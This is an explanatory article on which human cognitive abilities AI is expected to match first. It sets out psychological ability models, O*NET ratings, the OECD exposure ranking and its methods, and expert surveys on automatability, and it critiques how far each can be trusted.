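# Which human cognitive abilities artificial intelligence is expected to match first

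## What counts as a cognitive ability, and what it means to match one

A cognitive ability is a lasting capacity for one kind of mental work, such as remembering, reasoning or comparing. Machines have never acquired these abilities evenly. Pocket calculators, for example, have been better than people at addition for half a century but cannot read a shopping list. Economists, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have therefore tried to rank human abilities by how soon machines will perform as well as people. *Artificial intelligence and jobs* (Green, 2023), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation of mostly rich countries, reproduces an often-cited ranking with information ordering, memorisation and perceptual speed at the top.

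A reliable order in which AI will match human abilities would be useful. A person choosing a trade could see which parts of it machines will take on early, a school could decide how much time to spend on memorization, and a forecaster could say which occupations will change soon and which much later. Governments already publish material for this purpose. In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorted 831 occupations into four classes by how far their work overlaps with what AI can do. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, BLS gave career planning as a reason but called any effect of AI on employment highly uncertain.

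What such an order would tell anyone depends on two words, "ability" and "match", and both are slipperier than they look.

### How psychologists infer abilities

Psychologists infer abilities by giving many tests to many people and looking at which scores rise and fall together. The British psychologist Charles Spearman did this in 1904, mostly with school-like tasks, and found that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on any other. Later studies have found the same pattern. Spearman attributed it to a single general factor, now written *g*. *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, Kyllonen's chapter for an OECD project on future skills, reports that the general factor accounts for 30 to 70% of the differences between people on any one test.

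*g* leaves much of the variation in test scores unexplained. Someone who matches rows of digits quickly also tends to match rows of pictures quickly, more so than *g* alone would predict. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave a broader set of tests to a larger group of college students and found seven clusters of related abilities, including associative memory and perceptual speed.

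The method behind these findings is factor analysis. In a simple version, a person's score on a test is a sum of three parts:

score = *a* × *g* + *b* × *f* + *s*

Here *g* is the person's standing on the general factor, *f* is their standing on a narrower factor that only similar tests share, and *s* is whatever is specific to that one test, including luck. Each test has fixed weights *a* and *b*, which the analyst estimates by finding the values that best reproduce the observed correlations. Suppose two tests have weights of 0.7 and 0.6 on *g* and nothing else in common. If all scores and factors are standardized and the factors are independent, the tests should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. If the observed correlation is 0.67, a shared narrower factor with a weight of 0.5 on each test would explain the extra 0.25. Psychologists use the word "ability" for a surplus like this that recurs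 across many tests. It is a finding about how people differ from one another, which is one reason to doubt that it carries over to machines.

The most widely used classification of these factors is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. John Carroll reanalysed 460 sets of test correlations from almost a century of research and in 1993 sorted the results into three levels. Other researchers later merged his scheme with an older one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. The model's lowest level contains 80 or so narrow abilities, each measured by a family of very similar tests. The middle level contains roughly eight to ten broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned from their culture, vocabulary above all), short-term memory, long-term storage and retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed.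 The top level is *g*.

The model is not fully settled. Kyllonen notes that Carroll grouped the factors partly by informed but subjective judgement, and critics complain that the model includes too many abilities on too little evidence. The number of broad abilities also keeps changing, and the review *Giftedness* describes a later version with 16. Any ranking of cognitive abilities therefore depends on which list it uses.

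### The list that most AI studies use

Studies of AI and work usually take their list of abilities from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of more than 900 occupations. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's impact on work and found that 16 used O\*NET data. The database covers 52 abilities in four groups: 21 cognitive, 9 physical (such as stamina), 10 psychomotor (such as finger dexterity) and 12 sensory (such as night vision). O\*NET's *Browse by Abilities* divides the cognitive group further, as follows.

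| Subgroup | Cognitive abilities |
|---|---|
| Verbal | Oral comprehension, written comprehension, oral expression, written expression |
| Idea generation and reasoning | Fluency of ideas, originality, problem sensitivity, deductive reasoning, inductive reasoning, information ordering, category flexibility |
| Quantitative | Mathematical reasoning, number facility |
| Memory | Memorisation |
| Perceptual | Speed of closure, flexibility of closure, perceptual speed |
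| Spatial | Spatial orientation, visualisation |
| Attentiveness | Selective attention, time sharing |

Information ordering means arranging things or actions by a given rule, such as putting numbers in sequence or assembling a wind turbine in the right order. Problem sensitivity is noticing that something is wrong or soon will be, and doesn't include solving the problem. Time sharing is switching back and forth between two or more sources of information.

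Eight trained analysts rate every occupation on every ability, once for importance (from 1 to 5) and once for the level the job requires (from 0 to 7). Burgoyne and Reeder (2025), in *O\*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities*, explain that the database uses analysts to rate abilities, but workers to describe their own tasks, because analysts probably understand the abilities better and some workers may inflate their ratings to influence pay or training. The analysts agree closely, with a median reliability of 0.98 in the reported batch of 78 occupations, where 1 is perfect consistency. Some of that agreement may arise because analysts who re-rate an occupation can consult its earlier average ratings. The ratings cover only what a job requires of a person and don't assess what machines can do.

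In the same batch of 78 occupations, the analysts judged only one of the 21 cognitive abilities, spatial orientation, irrelevant to any occupation. They judged it irrelevant to 35, and peripheral vision, a sensory ability, irrelevant to 45. So almost every job needs some memory and some perceptual speed, but occupations differ in how much they need.

Kyllonen judges the cognitive part of O\*NET to be largely consistent with the CHC model, but the two do not divide abilities in exactly the same way. O\*NET has a single entry for memory, while the CHC model separates short-term memory, such as repeating a list of words straight back, from long-term storage and retrieval, such as recalling a name some days after learning it. A machine could be very good at one and poor at the other, and the single O\*NET entry would not show the difference.

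### Memorisation, closure and perceptual speed

O\*NET defines memorisation as the ability to remember information such as words, numbers, pictures and procedures. It gives everyday examples for points on its scale to help its analysts judge levels. Remembering the number of one's bus is level 1, reciting the first names of five people one has just met is level 4, and reciting a 300-word speech after 15 minutes of study is level 6. In a typical test item, a person studies "lamp–river", "spoon–letter" and a dozen more word pairs, then sees "lamp" alone and has to supply "river". The pairs are arbitrary, so general knowledge helps little and the person has to learn something new during the test.

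Speed of closure is the ability to quickly see scattered or incomplete information as a meaningful whole. "Closure" is a term from the psychology of perception for completing a pattern. O\*NET's examples are recognising a song from its first few notes, reading messy handwriting and interpreting patterns on a weather radar. Psychologists test this ability on paper with fragmented pictures. For example, a person has to recognise a dog from the few black blotches that remain of a drawing. The 1976 *Kit of Factor-Referenced Cognitive Tests*, from the American testing organisation ETS, includes three tests of speed of closure, among them Gestalt Completion and Snowy Pictures.

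Flexibility of closure is the ability to find a known pattern in distracting material. O\*NET's moderately difficult example is looking for a golf ball in tall grass, and its hard example is spotting camouflaged animals from a moving vehicle. The classic test item shows a simple geometric shape next to a tangle of lines that contains it, and the person has to find the shape in the tangle. Some discussions use the term perceptual closure for this ability together with speed of closure, in which the person doesn't know the pattern in advance.

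Both differ from ordinary object recognition, though writing about AI can easily confuse them with it. The Woodcock-Johnson tests, a widely used battery, also include a task in which people name pictured objects, but it is scored as knowledge of words. The difficulty in naming a clear picture of an anvil is knowing the word, whereas everybody knows the word "dog" and the difficulty with a fragmented picture of one is putting the pieces together. Correctly labeling clear photographs is therefore little evidence of a program's ability at closure.

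Perceptual speed is the ability to compare letters, numbers, objects or pictures quickly and accurately, whether they appear side by side or one after the other. It also includes comparing an object in view with a remembered one. In a picture-matching item, the person marks which of several similar drawings on the right is identical to the one on the left. The Woodcock-Johnson version with digits gives people three minutes to circle the two matching numbers in each row of six. Almost anyone would get every item right with enough time, so the score depends on speed. O\*NET's examples range from sorting mail by ZIP code without time pressure to inspecting electrical parts for defects as they pass on a fast assembly line.

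O\*NET separates reaction time from perceptual speed, classing it as a psychomotor ability, the ability to respond quickly with the hand, finger or foot when a signal appears. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian stepping into the road has one signal and nothing to compare it with. Carroll also separated the two, listing perceptual speed under both visual perception and cognitive speediness, and simple reaction time under neither. An AI system that answers in milliseconds may have something like a short reaction time and still pick the wrong picture from the row.

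### Four meanings of "match"

A printed telephone directory stores more numbers than any person could remember, but it cannot learn. Whether it matches human memory depends on which of four meanings of "match" we use.

A psychologist would naturally say that a machine matches a human ability when it scores at least as well as a stated group of people, such as average adults or trained experts, on a test designed for humans. On a memory test that asks for subscribers' numbers, a telephone directory, with someone to turn the pages, would beat everyone. It would score zero on a memory test that uses a new list of word pairs, because nothing can be added to it after printing. Whether the directory matches human memory therefore depends on which test is used.

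An employer usually cares that the work gets done, however it is done. By this standard the directory was a great success, because it spared people the trouble of memorising numbers, even though alphabetical order works nothing like human recall. Green gives the example of a warehouse where workers walk to the shelves to pick items for each order. If the firm installs AI that queues the shelves and moves them to the worker, workers no longer need to make that walk, even though no machine has learned to walk.

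Matching a human ability also involves performing reliably in real settings, where conditions change and information may come in a form the test did not include. The picture-matching test of perceptual speed, for example, uses clean drawings on white paper. An inspector on an assembly line has to spot defects despite grease, glare and an unannounced change of supplier, for a whole shift, and a missed defect costs money. A high score on the test is some evidence of performance on the line, but I would not call it strong evidence without trials there.

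Matching people on cost matters most for jobs. Green gives the standard economic argument that firms replace labour with AI where the technology can do the task and do it for less. AI can meet the first condition without meeting the second. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues, which found that only a minority of the visual tasks open to AI would have been cost-effective to automate at the prices of the time. Firms may also choose a machine that does the work somewhat worse than a person if it is cheap enough.

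"AI matches people at memorisation" is therefore an unfinished sentence. It needs a test or a task, and it needs to say which people.

### Abilities, tasks and exposure

An ability belongs to a person, while a task is a unit of work that produces a result. A task usually requires several abilities, and an occupation is a set of tasks. A warehouse picker, for example, reads an order, walks to the right shelves and takes down the items. Reading the order takes written comprehension, finding a particular box among lookalikes takes flexibility of closure, checking its code against the order takes perceptual speed, and lifting it takes strength. A machine that compares codes better than any picker has matched people at one ability, on one part of one task, and the picker is still needed for the rest.

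Studies that relate machine capabilities to jobs often report exposure, meaning how far AI applications overlap with an ability or an occupation. Exposure counts this overlap equally whether the AI would replace the worker or help. Automatability is narrower, measuring how far existing technology could do the work of an ability or a task without a person. A spelling checker overlaps heavily with a proofreader's work, so the proofreader's exposure is high, but automatability is lower if somebody still has to decide about each word the software flags.

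Studies do not always distinguish automation from assistance to workers. Of the 19 that Putka and colleagues reviewed, seven measured exposure in general and only three measured automation alone; most of the rest tried to separate automation from assistance. Felten, Raj and Seamans, whose work underlies the ranking in the OECD report, measured exposure and described themselves as "agnostic about whether or when AI will augment or replace human labor". Memorisation therefore ranks high because people saw many links between memory and AI applications in fields where AI was advancing, not because anyone had tested a machine's memory against a person's.

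Sartor and colleagues, who apply the same 52 abilities to robots, describe their exposure scores as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work, because the scores leave out readiness, cost and adoption. BLS says its own four exposure classes do not show which occupations will lose jobs or which are safe.

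## The view that memory and perceptual abilities come first

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors took nearly the opposite view of memory and perception. They were planning research on air traffic control and wanted a general rule for dividing the work between people and machines. Their answer, now known as the Fitts list, names six things that people appeared to do better than the machines of the day and five that the machines appeared to do better. Engineers were still citing it sixty years later. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the original list, which is shortened below.

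| People better in 1951 | Machines better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to signals and applying great force precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
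| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts credited machines with only brief memory, which holds information for a moment and then erases it. He saw humans as better at keeping facts for years, recalling the right one when it mattered, and perceiving patterns.

The authors warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and in 1962 Fitts called his own effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". By then he was arguing that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function, they have a mathematical model of it, and engineers should be able to build a machine that performs it as well or better. In his view, if nobody can build the machine, psychologists don't yet understand the function. On that theory, machines would match human abilities in roughly the order in which psychologists explained them.

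Machine learning lets a program work out its own rules from a large number of examples, so nobody has to write down how a person recognises a face. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou listed face recognition, lip-reading and answering general-knowledge questions among the things computers did better than people, at least in some circumstances.

*Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (De Winter and Hancock, 2015) reports a survey on the list's eleven entries, answered by 249 engineering students and 2,948 crowdsourced respondents from 103 countries. The respondents judged that machines now surpassed people at detection, perception and long-term memory, three of the six abilities that Fitts had listed as human strengths. The survey recorded opinions and did not test any machines.

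### The OECD ranking

The ranking that Green reproduced also reverses Fitts on memory and pattern perception. It comes from Georgieff and Hyee (2021), *Artificial intelligence and employment*, an OECD working paper about whether the number of jobs had grown or shrunk in the occupations most exposed to AI. Georgieff and Hyee used figures for how far AI had advanced between 2010 and 2015 in applications related to each of 35 human abilities. The abilities ranked in this order, from highest to lowest.

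| Place | Abilities |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Information ordering, memorisation, perceptual speed, speed of closure, flexibility of closure |
| 6–12 | Category flexibility, selective attention, colour discrimination, deductive reasoning, visualisation, spatial orientation, near vision |
| 13–19 | Inductive reasoning, number facility, mathematical reasoning, depth perception, problem sensitivity, time sharing, speech recognition |
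| 20–27 | Written comprehension, fluency of ideas, rate control, written expression, oral comprehension, oral expression, speech clarity, originality |
| 28–35 | Finger dexterity, wrist-finger speed, manual dexterity, arm-hand steadiness, stamina, static strength, dynamic strength, trunk strength |

Perceptual speed ranks third, and the two closure abilities rank fourth and fifth. Memorisation is also in the top five, so four of the five are memory or perceptual abilities.

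Three kinds of strength come last in the table, even though Fitts counted applying great force among the things machines do well. This is largely because Georgieff and Hyee measured AI as software and treated the machinery that lifts, grips and steers as robotics. For the same reason, drivers have below-average exposure despite all the work on driverless cars. The low rankings of strength and dexterity are therefore not evidence that machines are weak.

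Georgieff and Hyee dropped the 17 of O\*NET's 52 abilities that they could not link to a task in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, their source of information about what workers do. All 17 are physical, psychomotor or sensory, so all 21 cognitive abilities remain. One of the dropped abilities is reaction time, which is close to the quick response to signals that Fitts assigned to machines.

The key findings of the OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2021) list information ordering, memorisation, perceptual speed and deductive reasoning as areas where AI had made significant progress. They omit both closure abilities, although these rank above deductive reasoning, which is ninth on the full list.

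### How the scores were made

The method came from outside the OECD. Felten, Raj and Seamans first set it out in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018). Georgieff and Hyee took their data from a longer paper by the same team, *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

The starting point was a public record of AI results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights organisation, followed 16 applications of AI and collected measurements for them, such as the error rates of image-recognition programs. Nine of the applications had advanced in the period:

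- abstract strategy games, such as chess and go
- real-time video games
- image recognition
- answering questions about images
- image generation
- reading comprehension
- language modelling, which means predicting or imitating human language
- translation
- speech recognition

Felten and colleagues converted the measurements to a common scale, so that each application had one score for its progress from 2010 to 2015.

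They then linked applications to abilities with a survey. For each application, they asked 200 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, whether it could be used for a given ability (for example, whether image recognition could be used for near vision). The share who answered yes became the strength of the link.

An ability's score is the sum of share times progress over the nine applications:

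score = *x*₁ × *p*₁ + *x*₂ × *p*₂ + … + *x*₉ × *p*₉

Here *x*₁ is the share of respondents who linked the first application to the ability, and *p*₁ is that application's progress score. Suppose there were only two applications, image recognition with a progress score of 0.5 and translation with 0.1. If 80% of respondents say that image recognition can be used for an ability, and 40% say the same of translation, the ability's score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.44. Image recognition contributes 0.40 of that, partly because more respondents linked it to the ability but mainly because its progress score is five times as high.

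The published scores are relative, running from 0 for the lowest-scoring ability to 1 for the highest. Information ordering's score of 1 means only that no other ability on the list scored higher, and some respondents may have seen a link for trunk strength even though it scored 0.

The same team later dropped the progress scores because they wanted a forward-looking measure, and the older one covered 2010–15. In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) added a tenth application, the recognition of instrumental music. They then summed each ability's relatedness scores for the ten applications, which came from a Mechanical Turk survey and ranged from 0 to 1. An ability rated 0.5 for every application would have a total of 5.0.

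This change can reorder the abilities. In the two-application example, the ability with links of 0.8 and 0.4 scores 0.44 under the older formula and 1.2 under the newer one. A second ability, with links of 0.4 to image recognition and 0.9 to translation, scores 0.29 under the older formula but 1.3 under the newer one, which moves it ahead of the first. Felten and colleagues chose equal weights for simplicity and to avoid arbitrary decisions about which applications matter more. They acknowledge that a plain sum ignores any interaction between applications.

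Under either formula, an ability scores higher if it seems somewhat relevant to every application. Suppose all nine applications had each made progress of 0.2. An ability that half the respondents linked to every application would score 0.9, while one that 90% linked to the four language applications and nobody linked to the other five would score only 0.72. Remembering things and putting them in order play some part in games, pictures and texts, which may be one reason why memorisation and information ordering lead the list while written expression, which has an obvious connection with several applications, is twenty-third.

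### The argument from three techniques

A survey of Mechanical Turk workers doesn't explain why memory and perception should be easy for machines. Green calls the overlap between the leading abilities and AI "straightforward" and illustrates it with O\*NET's examples of speed of closure. Felten and colleagues go a little further, noting that AI is known to suit classification, categorisation and pattern recognition, and that perception may be closely involved in such tasks. A fuller argument, reconstructed here rather than quoted from any of these authors, pairs each ability with one technique.

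Memorisation corresponds to storage and indexing in a computer. A sales assistant who learns a price list by heart spends hours on it and soon begins to forget, whereas a computer copies the list once, keeps it exactly and uses an index to find any price without searching the whole list. If remembering at work means having the right fact available when it is needed, a machine with a large store and a good index can already do this for more facts than anyone could learn.

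Closure belongs with pattern recognition. People can read a smudged word because they have seen so many clear ones. A program can get the same advantage from a large collection of examples, which lets it pick the word that best fits the smudge. Flexibility of closure requires only a small change, since the program is given the pattern and searches for it in each part of a cluttered picture.

Perceptual speed is associated with deep learning, a kind of machine learning that uses many layers of simple computing units. A deep-learning program can turn pictures into lists of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. A computer can compare two lists in a tiny fraction of a second, and it doesn't slow down over the course of a shift.

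The argument is attractive because it relies on things that computers plainly do well. It also explains what Fitts got wrong in 1951, when machines had little storage and no way of learning patterns from examples. Both limits have since gone. People who hold this view would expect more examples and more storage to solve the remaining difficulties, such as poor lighting or an incomplete database, without any new idea.

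Memory's high rank is hard to read as progress in AI, however, because ordinary software such as databases and indexes already stores and retrieves information. Georgieff and Hyee themselves count record-keeping and searching for information among the routine tasks that earlier computers could do, yet they describe the abilities at the top of their list as ones that non-routine tasks require. Information ordering raises the same problem, because conventional programs already arrange things by a given rule. Respondents who linked these abilities to AI applications may have been thinking of what computers do in general. If so, the top two rankings are weak evidence of what AI achieved between 2010 and 2015.

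### Weaknesses in the ranking

The links between applications and abilities are the opinions of gig workers who were not chosen for their knowledge of AI. Georgieff and Hyee acknowledge in a footnote that the workers' background is unknown, that they may not be AI experts, and that this could be a weakness of the measure. Respondents had to judge, for example, whether translation could be used for flexibility of closure, which requires some idea of how translation programs work and a precise understanding of an ability that most people have never heard of.

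Felten and colleagues can reply that in 2021 they repeated the calculation using only respondents with graduate degrees, or degrees in computer science or engineering, and the pattern of links between applications and abilities remained consistent. They also found that using different sets of applications made little difference, because every application was most closely related to cognitive and sensory abilities. Employers also asked for more AI skills in job advertisements for occupations that scored higher on their measure.

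Georgieff and Hyee checked their results by replacing the survey data on what workers do with O\*NET's ratings for the United States, and found that the same occupations were exposed. They also tried two measures that avoid the Mechanical Turk survey. Tolan and colleagues' measure uses AI researchers' judgments of which abilities an AI test requires, and Webb's compares the wording of patents with the wording of job descriptions. They found the same relationship between exposure and employment with both measures, though the results for working hours were less clear.

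These checks are reasonable for a measure built to compare occupations, and they support the broad finding that AI software has more to do with cognitive work than with physical work. They say less about the order of the cognitive abilities. If memorisation and written comprehension exchanged scores, a lawyer's exposure would hardly change, because lawyers need plenty of both, so checks on occupations could come out well even if the order were wrong. The comparison with better-educated respondents tests the order more directly, but people with engineering degrees are not necessarily experts in AI, and educated people can share a mistaken impression.

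More basically, nobody tested machines against people for the ranking, so the numbers don't fully support Green's description of it as showing where AI had made the most progress in "replicating human performance". A program can improve a great deal and still be far worse than people, and a program that was already excellent in 2010 had little room to improve.

Inductive reasoning is thirteenth on the list and number facility, the ability to do arithmetic quickly and correctly, is fourteenth. By 2015 machines had been better than people at arithmetic for decades, but Georgieff and Hyee name inductive reasoning as an ability that AI "does not currently possess". If the list showed the order in which machines match people, number facility would be at or near the top and inductive reasoning much lower. So memorisation's second place is not enough to show that machines had matched human memory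 or were about to.

The same caution applies to the seven applications that the calculation left out. With no recorded progress, they would have added nothing to any ability's score. But an application can show no progress because the problem is too hard or because it is already solved, and these two explanations have opposite implications for which abilities machines match first.

The data are also old. The progress scores stop in 2015, and Felten and colleagues note that the foundation's project has been less active since 2017. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made language models widely known, appeared in November 2022. Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text, and Green reports that ChatGPT could write and pass exams in law and business. The six lowest of the 21 cognitive abilities in the ranking are written comprehension, fluency of ideas, written expression, oral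 comprehension, oral expression and originality, which include all four of O\*NET's verbal abilities. Anyone who had used the ranking in 2021 to guess where AI would next make a striking advance would have guessed wrong.

Georgieff and Hyee were describing the years 2010–15 and did not offer the order as a forecast, so it is a mistake for others to treat it as one. Green, who wrote after ChatGPT's release, warned readers to interpret these measures with caution and said that both the range of exposed occupations and the extent of their exposure might grow rapidly.

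*Benchmarking the Future of Work* (Gulati, 2025) replaces the outdated record of progress with newer data. It links the same 52 abilities to results on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, in areas that include language, reasoning and vision. The result is still a measure of exposure, though.

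## What AI experts say when surveyed

For the OECD ranking, gig workers judged whether AI applications were related to an ability. In surveys, AI researchers have usually had to answer the harder questions of which work machines can do without a person and when machines will be able to do the rest. Researchers often answer by naming bottleneck abilities, which machines lack and which therefore keep a person in the job. Such a list shows only which abilities AI is expected to match last, not the order in which it is expected to match the others.

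### The three bottlenecks of 2013

The best-known list comes from *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by the Oxford economist Carl Frey and machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne. The paper is famous for estimating that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne first labeled 70 occupations by hand, with help from machine-learning researchers at a workshop. They labeled an occupation 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if they thought it couldn't. They left out occupations they were unsure about.

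They had also identified three kinds of work that engineers found hard to automate, and they picked nine O\*NET variables to represent them.

| Bottleneck | O\*NET variables |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, working in cramped spaces and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

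Frey and Osborne used the 70 labels to train a statistical model of how the nine variables related to automatability, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Because they chose the variables beforehand, the model could not have found a fourth bottleneck. It had no information about memorisation or perceptual speed.

The variables come from different parts of O\*NET, which classes negotiation as a skill and fine arts as a field of knowledge. Only three of the variables (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and originality) are among O\*NET's 52 abilities, and only originality is cognitive. On these three, Frey and Osborne agree with the OECD ranking, which places originality last of the 21 cognitive abilities and both kinds of dexterity lower still.

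*Automation, skills use and training*, a 2018 OECD paper by Nedelkoska and Quintini, still used the same list of bottlenecks. It estimated the automation risk of individual jobs from workers' answers to the Survey of Adult Skills.

### Two kinds of perception

Frey and Osborne called perception a bottleneck, while the OECD ranking puts perceptual speed third and the two closure abilities just behind it. Most of this apparent contradiction arises because none of the three variables Frey and Osborne used for "perception and manipulation" measures how well people perceive. Two concern the hands, and the third concerns the space in which a person has to work.

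Frey and Osborne were thinking of robots, which need perception to move and handle things. A plumber under a sink has to find a leaking joint by torchlight, work out which way it turns and get a wrench onto it without cracking the pipe next to it. The plumber uses perceptual speed when checking the new part's number against the old one. A machine could be excellent at comparing part numbers but unable to repair the joint.

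Some of the conflict is real, though. Flexibility of closure, the ability to find things in clutter, came fifth in the OECD ranking, but Frey and Osborne named cluttered scenes as something machines still handled badly. Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* that experts consulted by the OECD in 2022 agreed that picking objects out of cluttered spaces remained hard for robots. The most likely explanation is that the OECD ranking scored progress, and image-recognition programs had improved a great deal but still couldn't match people at finding things in clutter.

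### Rating tasks instead of occupations

Labelling a whole occupation 1 or 0 is crude, since most occupations mix easy and hard tasks. In a later study, *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019) asked 156 experts in machine learning, robotics and related fields whether existing technology could automate individual tasks. The tasks were the five most important in each of 70 occupations. The experts gave 4,599 ratings on a scale from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today).

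Duckworth and colleagues then worked out in several steps which abilities mattered:

1. They combined the ratings of each task, using a method that estimates how reliable each expert is from how far that expert agrees with the others.
2. They grouped similar tasks from different occupations into "work activities", such as routing mail. This gave them 314 activities with expert labels.
3. They described each activity with 120 numbers from O\*NET, covering 35 skills, 33 areas of knowledge and all 52 abilities.
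4. They trained a model to predict the experts' scores from those numbers and used it to fill in scores for the remaining activities, more than 1,700 of them.
5. For each of the 120 features, they calculated how much the predicted score changes, on average, when the feature's importance rises by one point on a five-point scale.

A positive figure in the last step means activities that need more of the ability tend to be easier to automate. Duckworth and colleagues list the 25 features with the highest figures and the 25 with the lowest. The table shows those most relevant to the ranking of abilities.

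| Feature | Change in automatability per point |
|---|---|
| Number facility | +0.11 |
| Mathematical reasoning | +0.08 |
| Perceptual speed | +0.06 |
| Finger dexterity | +0.06 |
| Flexibility of closure | +0.04 |
| Spatial orientation | +0.04 |
| Manual dexterity | +0.03 |
| Social perceptiveness | −0.06 |
| Negotiation | −0.06 |
| Fine arts | −0.11 |
| Programming | −0.14 |
| Installation | −0.18 |

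Perceptual speed and flexibility of closure are on the easier side in the experts' ratings, as in the OECD ranking, but their effects are small. If the slope stayed constant, raising perceptual speed from the bottom of the importance scale to the top would add only 0.24 to a score that runs from 1 to 4. Memorisation, speed of closure and information ordering are in neither list, so their effects must lie between about −0.06 and +0.03. The experts' ratings don't support the high OECD rankings of these three abilities. Number facility appears much easier for AI than its fourteenth place in the OECD ranking suggests, which fits the history of calculators.

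In Duckworth and colleagues' model, fine arts, negotiation and social perceptiveness lower a task's automatability, much as Frey and Osborne would have predicted. Dexterity raises it, although they had called dexterity a bottleneck. The disagreement probably comes from how the model describes tasks. Each task gets the O\*NET ratings of its occupation, so arguing in court and reading statutes start with the same ratings for a lawyer. Many jobs that require dexterity are in factories, where the workpiece always arrives in the same position. The model's 120 features also leave out working conditions such as cramped space, so it cannot distinguish this factory work from dexterous work done under a sink.

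The experts' ratings look more like Frey and Osborne's list. The experts gave "connect electrical components or equipment" the lowest possible score, 1.0, while the model predicted 2.69. Duckworth and colleagues describe this as one of several cases where the model underestimated the difficulty of dexterous work.

The ratings also show that two tasks can both involve "perception" and still score very differently. Experts scored counting prison inmates at 4.0 and locating suspicious objects or vehicles at 1.0. Both tasks require looking carefully at a scene, but everybody knows what to look for when counting inmates. Deciding that a parked van is suspicious requires some idea of what normally happens in that street, and at least part of that would fall under problem sensitivity in O\*NET.

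All of these figures are somewhat uncertain because the model predicts only moderately well. Its predictions fell within half a point of the experts' score 64.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% if every activity were given the average score. A difference of 0.02 between two abilities therefore means very little, and the smaller effects could even change sign with a different sample of occupations.

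Programming now looks like the experts' clearest misjudgement. Duckworth and colleagues remarked at the time that the strongest bottlenecks to automation included the experts' own work, and that their respondents were "relatively safe, or misperceive themselves to be". In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the month before.

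### Rating the abilities themselves

*What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, a 2022 working paper by another OECD team, Lassébie and Quintini, uses a 2021 survey about abilities instead of tasks. Specialists from several fields of AI rated how automatable 98 skills and abilities were. They considered robotics as well as software, so strength and dexterity were assessed more fairly than in the gig-worker ranking.

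By then, the experts' views had shifted somewhat from those of 2013. Lassébie and Quintini conclude that advances in AI and robotics had made several high-level cognitive skills automatable. Highly skilled occupations were still among the least at risk because they also required skills and abilities that remained bottlenecks to automation. Green compares these results with the exposure scores and finds that quite different occupations rank high on each. Managers, for instance, are among the most exposed to AI but also among the least at risk of automation.

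A job's exposure to AI rises with each required ability that AI affects, but a manager may keep the job if AI lacks just one of those the job requires.

An occupation's average score can hide the bottlenecks that the survey was meant to identify. Lassébie and Quintini averaged the experts' ratings over all the skills and abilities an occupation uses, giving more weight to the important ones. A job with two equally important abilities, one rated 5 for automatability and the other 1, averages 3, the same as a job with two abilities rated 3. But in the first job the machine can do half the work very well and cannot do the other half, while in the second it can do all of the work moderately well.

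### Experts who did not know what they were rating

When experts are asked whether AI can do inductive reasoning, each has to imagine a task, and different experts will imagine different ones. The OECD's project on AI and future skills has tried for years to avoid this problem. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) continues work that began with a pilot in which experts judged whether computers could answer the questions on an adult literacy test. Adults had taken the same test, so the OECD could compare the experts' judgments of computers with real human scores.

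School-type tests cover only a small part of what people do at work, so the project turned to the practical examinations that certify people for a trade. Kalamova describes the first attempt, in July 2022, when 12 computer scientists rated their confidence, from 0 to 100%, that AI could carry out each of 13 tasks. The tasks came from German and American tests for six occupations, including dental assistant, cosmetologist and metalworker.

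The experts complained that the descriptions of occupational tests left out information they needed, even though the tests were in one sense more concrete than abilities, as intended. One task was to build a solid 3D model with design software, but the description didn't specify whether the object was a cup or a car. Some experts searched the internet to find out what the work involved.

The 12 experts' average confidence that a task was feasible for AI ranged from 10% to 92% across the 13 tasks. At least seven experts agreed on nine of the tasks, judging four feasible and five not. Averaged over all the tasks, the most sceptical expert's confidence was 30% and the most optimistic expert's was 73%.

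The length of a task's description may also have affected its rating, since tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings. A manicure, which was described briefly, got 35%, compared with 19% for a permanent wave, which was described at length. Kalamova acknowledges that the manicure may be easier because it doesn't involve putting chemicals on a customer's head. But if short descriptions do raise ratings, the same could happen with abilities, which O\*NET defines in a sentence.

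In September the project tried again with nine of the tasks. It added videos and asked the experts to rate AI on up to 18 capabilities, such as sensory perception and creativity, each with three levels. The videos helped, but the capability scales made matters worse because experts found the categories vague and could not tell what "human-level" meant. They also wanted to know whether "better" than a person referred to accuracy, speed or something else.

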